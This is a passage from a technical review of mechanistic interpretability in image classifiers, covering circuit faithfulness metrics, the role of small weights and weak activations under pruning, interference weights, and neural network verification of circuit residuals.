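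Circuit substitution accuracy subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, but this may penalise false alarms too lightly. Suppose a test set has 50 images of each of 1,000 categories, and the unpruned network recognises 26 of a category's 50 images and raises 20 false alarms among the other 49,950. It scores about 52%. If a larger constant lets the circuit recognise 45 images but causes 500 false alarms, the false-alarm rate is only 1%, so the score rises to 89%. That is 171% of the baseline, although 500 of the circuit's 545 detections are wrong. This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate is a share of all images from other categories, which seems to be Andrade and Konkle's definition. Fitting the same kind of constant to the unpruned logit would show how much of the 188% peak comes from the constant alone.

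The faithfulness score in Kim and colleagues' study has a different weakness. It subtracts the average of all the logits, so it penalises a circuit that raises every class equally. But if one competing class's logit rises by 5, the average over 1,000 classes rises by only 0.005, and the score barely changes even if that class becomes the top prediction. They also cap the score at 1, on the reasonable grounds that a circuit should reproduce the model, not outdo it. A circuit that would score above 1 therefore counts as perfectly faithful, although its residual isn't zero.

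The researchers checked for false positives in a separate experiment on the full ViT. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti feature. The researchers ablated this feature, along with a similarly misleading one for each of six other classes. The model's score for telling photographs of the class from photographs of the misleading cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The result supports the circuits as a guide to what the model uses, but the researchers kept nearly all of the network, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the circuits work alone.

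### Why 1,000 good circuits don't explain a 1,000-way classifier

Even if each class has an accurate circuit with 6% of the network, the circuits together may not explain the classifier, partly because their union may be most of the network. The 2026 AlexNet circuits keep about 93% of the weights in the first layer, falling to 5.2% in the sixth. Andrade and colleagues report that the median connection in the sixth layer appears in 3 of the 1,000 circuits. If this median covers all the connections in the layer, at least half of them belong to some circuit, although each circuit uses only about one in twenty.

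Keeping the circuits separate creates a different problem, because false responses add up across classes. Suppose each circuit works as a detector that wrongly responds to 1% of images from other classes. About ten of the 999 detectors for other classes would then respond to a typical photograph. To get below one false response per photograph, the false-response rate would have to be under about 0.1%, which a test on one class's images can't establish.

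One could instead choose the class whose circuit gives the highest logit, but this requires the circuits' logits to be on a common scale. Circuit substitution accuracy tests each circuit against 999 intact logits. If circuits supplied all 1,000 logits, each would have its own residual and fitted constant, and small errors that were harmless in the separate tests could change the predicted class.

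Żukowska and colleagues merged OpenCLIP circuits for two classes at a time, using the ten classes of Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet, and tested them on images of both classes. The merged circuits could tell the classes apart without further training. When the researchers searched directly for a circuit that separates two classes, most of its edges also appeared in circuits for the individual classes. These results are encouraging, and the test of merged circuits is a partial check on false positives, because a circuit that always gave the same answer would fail on half of the images. But ten classes make only 45 pairs, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 499,500, including many pairs of similar dog breeds.

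A class may not have a single circuit. Kim and colleagues caution that images of the same class may rely on different pathways, so averaging their circuits may not produce a meaningful one. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) found 17 circuits in ResNet-50 for one photograph of a scoreboard, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock, and 11 for a photograph of a window screen. Many of these concepts must also occur in photographs of other classes, and a list of circuits organised by class doesn't show how strongly a clock counts as evidence for a scoreboard compared with a church.

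A direct test would run one merged circuit on photographs from all 1,000 classes, including photographs the full network misclassifies, and report how often the circuit agrees with the full network and what share of the weights it keeps. None of these studies reports such a test, so it is still unknown how much of an ImageNet classifier's overall accuracy its circuits can reproduce.

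## What do the many small weights do?

Explanations of circuits usually cover the large weights and leave out the many small ones. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 small weights of size 0.01, and each multiplies an input of 1. If all the weights are positive, they add 10 to the neuron's total. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3 in size. But with a slight imbalance of 550 positive weights and 450 negative ones, the sum is 1.0, which could easily be more than one of the neuron's large weights contributes.

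Researchers can't tell from the size of the individual weights which case holds, so they have to remove small weights from trained networks and see what happens.

### Deleting the smallest weights

Engineers often prune a network to reduce the computation it needs. They usually retrain it afterwards, which lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones. To learn what the small weights did in the original network, it is better to delete them and leave the rest unchanged. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) does this with several ImageNet classifiers. The table gives its results for MobileNet, a small classifier.

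| Smallest weights deleted | Accuracy | Accuracy after resetting normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | |
| 40% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| 60% | 41.9% | 67.8% |
| 70% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 43.4% |

With 80% of its weights deleted, the network does no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so the small weights matter as a group. But the last column suggests that much of the damage has a simple cause.

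These networks use *batch normalisation*, which keeps each channel's values in a standard range by subtracting a stored average and dividing by a stored standard deviation. Both were computed before pruning. Deleting weights makes a channel's values vary less, but the network still divides them by the old standard deviation, so the signal shrinks.

For example, suppose a neuron has ten weights of size 0.3 and 1,000 of size 0.01, and its inputs vary independently with a variance of 1. The variance of its total is the sum of the squared weights, so their signs don't matter. The large weights contribute 0.9 and the small ones 0.1, so deleting the small weights leaves 90% of the variance. If the same thing happens in each of 25 layers, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of the variance is left at the end, and different images produce nearly the same activations. Saikumar and Varghese found that a small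 network with 90% of its weights deleted gave over 99% of test images the same label.

They fixed this by remeasuring the averages and standard deviations on 6,400 training images, without changing the remaining weights. ResNeXt-101, a much larger classifier, went from 4.1% accuracy to 78.9% with 80% of its weights still missing. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a mismatch in scale and offset, which two new numbers per channel could correct. The accuracy that this didn't restore, such as the ten points that MobileNet still lacks at 70% deletion, is better evidence that the small weights do image-specific work.

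If you test a circuit by keeping only its large weights, a very low score may mostly reflect the uncorrected scale, much as zeroed channels can lower the score in other ablation tests.

### Losses that the average hides

Networks that adapt to pruning during training can keep most of their accuracy, but the losses are uneven across classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each of several levels of pruning, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. With 90% of the weights removed, average ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average.

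Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the 5% significance level. The count was only slightly higher at 30% pruning, at 68, but rose to 170 at 50% pruning and 372 at 70%. The classes that did worse than average also differed from the average by more than the classes that did better.

Hooker and colleagues then looked for images on which the most common answer differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, they found 5,136, about 10% of the test set. Some of these differences are probably noise, since rounding the weights to 16 bits changed the most common answer on 2,019 images while leaving accuracy almost the same.

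The affected images were unusually hard. The unpruned network classified only 40% of them correctly. Participants in an 85-person study judged that 44% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found several objects in 59% of the affected images, compared with 40% of the others, and judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others.

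Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use most of their capacity to represent uncommon examples like these. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that hard images tend to have small margins, so almost any change to the network could flip their predicted labels, even if the deleted weights had no specific role in classifying them. Both explanations imply that a circuit made only of large weights would be least reliable on unusual images.

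The losses are also greater on noisy or altered images. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how many weights they could delete, with retraining, before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. For VGG16, a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, they could delete 98% of the weights when testing on ordinary images, but only 81% on average when they added effects such as noise, blur and fog. The network therefore needed nearly ten times as many weights (19% instead of 2%) to keep its accuracy on the altered images. The share they could delete fell from 86% to 64% for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but only from 98% to 96% for another network, WRN16-8.

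For a small network called ResNet-20, some kinds of image noise reduced the amount of pruning it could tolerate almost to zero, so any pruning might hurt its performance. The noise was mild enough that people could still recognise the images.

When Liebenwein and colleagues included altered images in training and retraining, they could again delete about 85% of ResNet-20's weights with little loss on either altered or unaltered images. A smaller set of weights can apparently learn to handle both if training requires it, so the deleted weights may not store knowledge about noisy images that the others couldn't. They acknowledge that the alterations in their test resembled those in training, so the recovery might be weaker for an unfamiliar kind of image.

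Both studies show what networks with fewer weights tend to get wrong. Neither directly measures what the deleted weights did in the original network, because the remaining weights adapted.

### Small weights inside a class's circuit

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, avoids this problem by deleting weights without retraining and then putting some of them back. Zhang deleted the 70% of weights with the lowest scores from DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. A weight's score is its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. For each of 100 classes, Zhang had already found a circuit containing about 15% of the original model's components. The test restored only deleted weights that connect two components of that circuit.

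These weights were a few percent of the total, but restoring them undid 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Accuracy on photographs of American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the weights in the alligator circuit. In a stricter comparison, which matched the two groups by layer and score, restoring the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage, while restoring the outside weights undid only 8%.

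The low-scoring weights that connect the parts of a class's circuit do something specific for that class. For alligators, they accounted for nearly half of the model's accuracy. A researcher who correctly identifies a circuit's components but explains only the large weights between them could still miss much of how the circuit works.

### Weights that matter to a few images

A weight's average effect can be tiny even if it determines the answer on a few images. One plausible use for such weights is memorising training examples that don't follow any general rule.

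Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by training a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the photographs. The model could learn these labels only by memorising them, and it gave the random label for 81.6% of those photographs.

They then split some of the weight matrices into directions, meaning patterns of change across many weights at once, and ranked the directions by *curvature*. Curvature measures how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move along a direction. If the curvature is low, the direction looks unimportant. Removing the low-curvature directions from the first and last MLP blocks had these effects:

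| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised random labels | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| True labels of the same photographs | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new photographs | 67.0% | 71.7% |

For a single memorised photograph, some direction in weight space typically has high curvature, because a small change to the weights along it makes the model forget the label. But each photograph depends on a different direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one photograph and 0 for 9,999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000. Averaged over all the photographs, their curvatures are 0.01 and 1, so the first direction looks a hundred times less important, even though it matters far more to its one photograph.

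A low-curvature direction can involve weights of any size, so these directions are not equivalent to small weights. Merullo and colleagues also tried a method closer to removing small weights, keeping only the directions that contribute most to the size of each matrix. This method removed the random labels equally well but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new photographs.

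The scrambled labels make memorisation easy to measure, but they are artificial. In models trained on clean data, low-curvature directions may also do more useful things. When Merullo and colleagues made a similar edit to a language model, its arithmetic performance fell by about a third.

It may also be impossible to assign each memorised image its own small set of weights. *Finding DoRI* (2025) studied image generators, not classifiers, and used different inputs to trigger the same memorised image. Two existing methods picked out different weights for each input, and these sets overlapped about as little as the sets for two different memorised images. Perhaps memorisation is easier to remove in bulk than to trace to specific weights for one image.

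### Interference weights

Some weights may do nothing useful. When features share space in superposition, the connections between them have to share space too, and this creates connections that aren't needed for the task.

Suppose a network needs to pass three features on to the next layer unchanged, but has only two numbers in which to store them. It can give each feature a direction of length 1 in a plane, with 120° between them. The effective connection from feature i to output j is then the dot product of their directions:

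U_ij = w_i · w_j

This is 1 when i and j are the same and −0.5 otherwise. The task needs a 1 from each feature to its own output and a 0 everywhere else, so the six connections of −0.5 are a by-product of the lack of space. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the copy is perfect. If the first two features are both active, each of their outputs is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should be.

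Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied larger networks of this kind, starting with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The useful weights were large and positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

Interference weights have at least two reasonable definitions. Under the first, interference is any difference between a network's weights and those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. Under the second, which is used here, a weight is interference if removing it alone does not raise the loss. If a connection is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1.0, it contains interference of −0.2 under the first definition but is a useful weight under the second.

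Interference weights are mostly small in the simplest toy networks. But they overlapped in size with useful weights in another toy network that Olah and colleagues built, where each output depends on several of 128 features stored in 16 dimensions. The size of an interference weight depends on the angle between two features, whereas the size of a useful weight depends on how strongly one feature should affect another, so neither kind has to be smaller. A large interference weight can remain after training if its two features rarely matter on the same input, because it then does little harm.

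The researchers call these results preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. If so, ignoring these weights may not be safe. A later section covers this issue.

### Counting helpful weights in a tiny language model

The most detailed measurement of interference weights in a trained network comes from a language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to split its MLP block into 4,096 features. They then multiplied the model's weight matrices together, as with the dot products in the example above, to calculate the direct connections between input tokens (words or pieces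 of words), positions, features and output logits. These connections are called *virtual weights*, and the model doesn't store them separately. There are about 331 million of them, more than 100 for every original parameter.

Each virtual weight gets two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed, using the KL divergence. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. For a weight w that feeds a logit directly, the first score is

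effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the output in question.

The formula shows why a weight's size can mislead. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 2 that supports an output with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. A weight ten times smaller, 0.2, that supports an output with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.0042, about 20 times as much.

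In one real example, the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to an output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It persists because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from the same token.

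Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights, about 230 million connections, raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats from a starting value of 3.38. (Nats are the units of loss when using natural logarithms.) Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. The effects of those 230 million connections must therefore either be extremely small in total or largely cancel. As in the opening example, they behave much more like weights with random signs than like weights that all have the same sign.

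Removing weights in order of size worked far worse. In MobileNet, by contrast, Saikumar and Varghese found that more sophisticated ways of choosing which weights to delete gained at most about two percentage points over choosing by size. Perhaps the results differ because training adjusts ordinary weights directly, while virtual weights are products of several matrices and can become large by accident.

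Pruning the virtual weights still doesn't produce a readable model. Keeping 15% of them leaves about 50 million, or 17 times the number of original parameters. Cutting them to roughly the original number severely damages performance. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these were too close to zero to be sure. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million of the 331 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count.

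Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of ranking weights would not help much. They think it is more promising to look for different features, because the same computation might need fewer connections when expressed in those features.

There seems to be no equivalent measurement for an image classifier. The effectiveness formula would work for connections to class logits, with p as the probability of a class, so the mathematics is probably not the obstacle. Zhang's restoration test is perhaps the closest vision result, but it restores ordinary weights in large groups and doesn't show which individual weights help. The edit by Merullo and colleagues improved accuracy on new photographs, so the parts it removed were harmful on balance, though the harm seems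 to come from memorised labels, not from a lack of space.

### Training networks to have few weights

One could train a network that has very few weights to begin with, instead of sorting useful small weights from useless ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does this for language models trained on computer code. After each training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

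For simple tasks, the resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One circuit determines whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, and the researchers could draw all nine of its connections. But its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the other 32 presumably serve other purposes.

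Even in these models, most of the remaining weights lack a simple explanation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) used a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters. A rule counted as an explanation if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all positions. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed this test in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

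Small circuits may not be accurate either. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which Jacob Drori found that readable circuits from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger sparse model can recover some of the lost performance, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. The method's creators doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge in late 2026.

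Pruning an ordinary vision model after training takes much less compute, but it doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. In a separate experiment, Zhang retrained pruned versions of DeiT-III and compared their circuits with the original's. The average class circuit contained 15.0% of the components in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. At 90% pruning, accuracy also fell from 83.7% to about 62%.

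Zhang hypothesises that a network can organise its computation around having few weights only if it has few weights during training. Testing this in vision would mean training the same kind of transformer with sparse weights from the start and measuring its class circuits.

Even if this worked, it would not explain the small weights in existing classifiers, because the sparse network would be a different model. The language-model researchers have made a first attempt to relate the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

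## What do weak activations contribute?

Unlits weights, a neuron's activation varies from image to image, so there can be a convincing explanation of its response to the images that activate it strongly and none for the many more that activate it weakly. Researchers mostly study the strong responses. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that most methods for explaining autoencoder features simply show the images that activate a feature most.

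An exception is *Curve Detectors*, which follows one of InceptionV1's curve neurons, called 3b:379, from its weakest responses to its strongest.

### One neuron across its whole range

Before ReLU, the neuron's total averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. When it does fire, the frequency of activations falls exponentially with their strength.

Because a random sample of images would contain almost no strong activations, Nick Cammarata, the lead author, took the same number of images from each band of 100 units of activation. He labelled over 800 of them by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He classed each image as a curve, an imperfect curve (for example, too flat or slightly misaligned), an opposing curve (more than 45° from the neuron's preferred orientation) or unrelated. These labels are the basis for the finding that strong activations reliably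 mean curves, while weak ones come from a mix of categories.

The bands are far from equally common. When activations are weighted by frequency, the strong ones are too rare to see on the study's plot. Even most images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. If we judge the neuron by this weighting, the name "curve detector" describes a tiny part of what it does.

Cammarata and colleagues prefer to multiply each activation by its frequency, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average activation. In this invented example, a neuron has only two levels of activity:

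| | Weak activation | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1 | 20 |
| Share of positions | 10% | 0.5% |
| Contribution to the average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the average square | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The weak activation is 20 times as common as the strong one, but both contribute equally to the average. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the average activation of 3b:379.

The result also depends on the choice of measure, as the last row of the table shows. If the aim is to capture how much the activation varies between images, squares are a better guide than averages, and the strong activation counts for 20 times as much as the weak one. Cammarata and colleagues also suspect that strong activations matter more than their contribution suggests, partly because some layers use max pooling, which passes on only the highest value in each neighbourhood.

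On the other hand, the very strongest activations contribute little to the average. Let s be the neuron's mean strength when it fires. If the strengths follow an exact exponential distribution, the activations above a strength t make up

e^(−t/s) of all firings and (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s) of the average activation.

The strongest 19% of firings then provide half of the average. Activations above 5s make up 0.7% of firings and provide 4% of the average. A researcher who looks only at the images that excite the neuron most would see a small part of its output by either measure.

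### The other 45%

Cammarata and colleagues think the remaining 45% consists of labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Their evidence for labelling errors comes from attribution, in which they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 and generated a picture of the result. For many images labelled as unrelated, the picture showed a subtle curve. Cammarata had also found faint curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of clear ones, because he began to see afterimages.

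This evidence is suggestive, but the method may be biased towards finding curves. The weights to 3b:379 favour pieces of a curve, so a picture built from them could look curved even if the photograph doesn't. One could check this by making the same kind of picture for images that leave the neuron just below zero. If those pictures looked equally curved, the method would provide poor evidence of labelling errors.

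Finding something else in common among the unrelated images, such as fur, would also count against the study's interpretation. The curve neurons have a slight preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, and the study mentions a hypothesis that this helps them detect fur in some contexts. The interpretation would also be in doubt if removing only the weak activations repeatedly harmed the same few classes, since random misfires shouldn't do that.

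Even if weak activations are misfires, they still reach the next layer and affect what the network computes. Calling them noise explains why they occur but not how they affect the logits. Their effects could add up across thousands of neurons, as the effects of small weights can.

### Neurons that do something else when they fire weakly

Other neurons seem to be less consistent than 3b:379 across activation levels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would miss its response to dog-like animals.

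They also measured how much the weaker activations matter. They zeroed each of ResNet-50's channels in turn and recorded the size of the effect on every ImageNet validation image, averaging the changes in accuracy and loss. Then they ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the channel. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect.

| Images that activate the channel most | Share of effect, all channels | Share of effect, last stage |
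|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

The 10% of images that activate a channel most strongly matter more than average, especially in later layers, but most of the effect comes from the other 90%. Part of this may be an artefact of ranking images by the channel's average activation over all positions. A photograph with one sharp curve in a corner would have a low average despite a strong activation at that spot. This is not a problem for the channels just before the logits, because the network itself averages those over positions.

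Oikarinen and Weng tried to explain the whole range of activations by describing each channel as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. To test a description, they replaced the channel's activations with values predicted from it. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means the loss changes as much as if the channel were fixed at its average, and 1 means the loss doesn't change. Their best method averaged 0.07 on the last stage of ResNet-50, compared with about 0.02 or less for methods that explain only the highest activations. By this test, even the better descriptions miss over 90% of what a channel's variation contributes.

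La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the non-zero activations of neurons in a ResNet-18 into five ranges and searched for concepts that matched each one. In the weakest range, 93% of neurons matched only generic labels, such as "black or blue or grey", which the search also returns for an untrained network, while no neurons matched only such labels in the two strongest ranges. Intermediate activations often matched the surroundings of the object that the strong ones detect, so some weak activity may carry information about context.

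Activations in the weakest range still affect the output. Masking them changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four ranges. The weakest range probably contains far more activations than the others, so each one would matter less, but together they affect nearly as many predictions. The paper doesn't make clear how many neurons were masked at once, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the ranges than as absolute figures.

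La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study of only the highest activations found 31%. Both figures are subjective, but they suggest that 3b:379 is unusually consistent.

### Setting weak activations to zero

A more direct test is to choose a threshold T, set every activation below T to zero, and measure accuracy as T rises. If accuracy stays level at first, the network doesn't need its weakest activations to choose the right class.

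Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) did something close to this on ResNet-50 in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Just before the logits, the network summarises an image as 2,048 channel averages. For each image, they set a fixed share of these averages to zero, starting with the lowest.

| Lowest channel averages removed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.13% |
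| 65% | 76.01% |
| 90% | 74.98% |
| 99% | 64.98% |

With 99% of activations removed, about 20 remain per image, and the network still picks the right one of 1,000 classes almost two-thirds of the time. The exact strength of the remaining activations hardly matters. With 90% removed and the remaining 10% replaced by random values between 0 and 10, accuracy was still 73.5%. Most of the information the classifier needs at this point in the network seems to lie in which channels are strongest.

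The weak averages do affect how well the network recognises images unlike those it was trained on, which accuracy doesn't measure. This recognition relies on a score computed from the network's logits. With a cutoff that accepted 95% of ordinary images as familiar, the unmodified network also accepted 58% of the unfamiliar ones. Removing the lowest 60% of channel averages reduced this to 50%, so the weak activations had apparently been making unfamiliar images look more familiar.

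These results apply to the last step of the network. Djurisic and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster when they removed activations in earlier layers. A strong activation at the end may also depend on many weak ones earlier, so the table doesn't show that 90% of the network's activity is dispensable.

*Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference* (Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues, 2020) raised the threshold separately in individual layers of ResNet-18. Low thresholds did not reduce accuracy and sometimes slightly improved it, perhaps by removing noise. But even at the highest harmless threshold for each layer, the share of activations equal to zero rose by less than 3% on average. This is much less than the 65% in the other study, though the two figures count different things. The 3% excludes the many activations that ReLU had already set to zero (about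 53% in ResNet-50).

Kurtz and colleagues also found a sharp limit on how high the activation threshold could be set in each layer. Retraining could restore full accuracy below that limit, but even extensive retraining could not do so above it. By contrast, accuracy tends to decline gradually as weights are deleted. The researchers suspect that a high threshold stops information from flowing through the layer, but they did not establish the cause.

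The amount of weak activity to remove depends on the architecture. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that only 6.3% of the MLP activations in a vision transformer were non-zero, after replacing its usual activation function, GELU, with ReLU so they could count zeros. They also report that transformers trained to keep only the few largest activations performed about as well as ordinary ones, and better on corrupted inputs. Because those networks were trained without weak activations, this result doesn't show what weak activations do in a network that has them.

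### Weak features in sparse autoencoders

Apparently nobody has published such an accuracy curve for a vision autoencoder's features. Gorton looked at images from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation, and found one example feature in each of five layers that was quite interpretable across all ten. If stronger activations are also exponentially rarer here, most activations would fall in the lowest one or two intervals, so those deserve the most attention.

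The closest evidence comes from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which compares autoencoders that allow different numbers of active features. In the first layer of CLIP, an autoencoder with about 57 active features per patch recovered 90.4% of the loss, and one with about 598 recovered 98.4%. The extra features therefore seem to carry some useful information. But the autoencoders were trained separately and have different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of any one feature's weak activations.

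The recovered share can also be misleading when comparing layers. In the second layer, an autoencoder with 250 active features recovered 91.4%, slightly more than the 57-feature autoencoder in the first. But it raised the loss by 1.11, while the first-layer autoencoder raised it by 0.09. The shares are similar because they are measured relative to the loss with the MLP output ablated, which is 16.3 in the second layer and 4.3 in the first.

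### Removing the neurons that are easiest to label

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and found little relationship between a neuron's selectivity and its importance. "Cat neurons", which fire only for cats, were no more important than neurons with confusing responses. This is evidence against the idea that performance rests mainly on strong, specific responses, because deleting the most selective neurons should then do the most damage.

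Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) found in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that the effect of zeroing units depends on their overall activity as well as their selectivity. For each class, they sorted the units in each layer of AlexNet into 16 equal groups by how much more each unit responded to that class than to others and how active it was overall. They then zeroed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

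Removing the units that were both most selective and most active did by far the most damage. In one layer, it lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Removing selective but less active units generally did much less damage, although a simple classifier could accurately predict the class from them. The pattern also appeared in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, though other groups also mattered in the last two.

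A unit can therefore carry clear information about a class without much effect on the answer. Overall activity seems to explain part of this difference, which fits the idea of weighing activations by their contribution. But how often a unit activates is a poor guide on its own. *Network Trimming* (2016) counted 631 neurons in VGG-16 that output zero more than 90% of the time, and proposed removing them because this would do little harm to overall accuracy. The curve neuron 3b:379 outputs zero 89% of the time, just below that cutoff.

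As in other ablation tests, low damage doesn't prove that a neuron is unimportant, because other neurons may provide the same information and average accuracy can hide large losses on a few classes.

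## Can the residual be bounded for every image in a region?

Deleting small weights or weak activations shows only what they do on the images tested. Ruling out a larger effect on any other image in a region requires a proof that covers every image in that region.

These proofs come from the field of *neural network verification*. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as every image whose pixels all differ from those of a given photograph by at most 0.01, and a property of the output, such as "dog has the highest logit". A program called a verifier then proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Most of this work concerns whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the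 latest round of a yearly contest that compares verifiers on speed and the size of network they can handle.

### A bound worked by hand

Suppose an explanation drops the term 0.1 × max(0, x − 0.5) from a class's logit, and the activation x lies between 0.4 and 0.7 for every image in the region. *Interval arithmetic* follows the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

1. Subtracting 0.5 gives a value between −0.1 and 0.2.
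2. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which leaves 0 to 0.2.
3. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0 to 0.02.

The dropped term can therefore raise the logit by at most 0.02 and can never lower it.

The method works less well on whole networks. Suppose the full model's logit is 2x plus the dropped term, and the circuit's logit is just 2x. The circuit's logit lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and the full model's lies between 0.8 and 1.42. A verifier that uses only these two ranges can bound the residual only between 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6 and 1.42 − 0.8 = 0.62. The real range is still 0 to 0.02, but the bound is looser because the two ranges don't reflect that both logits come from the same x.

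Better verifiers track how each value depends on the input. Because ReLU's graph has a bend, they enclose it between straight lines, which makes the bound somewhat looser. They can also split the region at the bend. Here, the dropped term is exactly zero when x is below 0.5 and 0.1x − 0.05 above it. But 30 neurons that could each be on or off have over a billion combinations, so a verifier can't always split enough to finish the proof.

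### Stacking the model and its circuit

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a verifier to bound the difference between a model and its circuit. Verifiers normally examine one network, so the researchers join the two into a single network with a shared input. For a ten-class problem, this network has twenty outputs, ten logits from the full model and ten from the circuit. Everything outside the circuit is held at a constant, which is zero in the experiments. The verifier then has to prove that

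|r_k(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in the region,

where r_k is the residual's entry for the correct class k, and δ is a chosen tolerance. This limits the circuit's output, whereas the certificates from Anani and colleagues concern which channels belong to the circuit.

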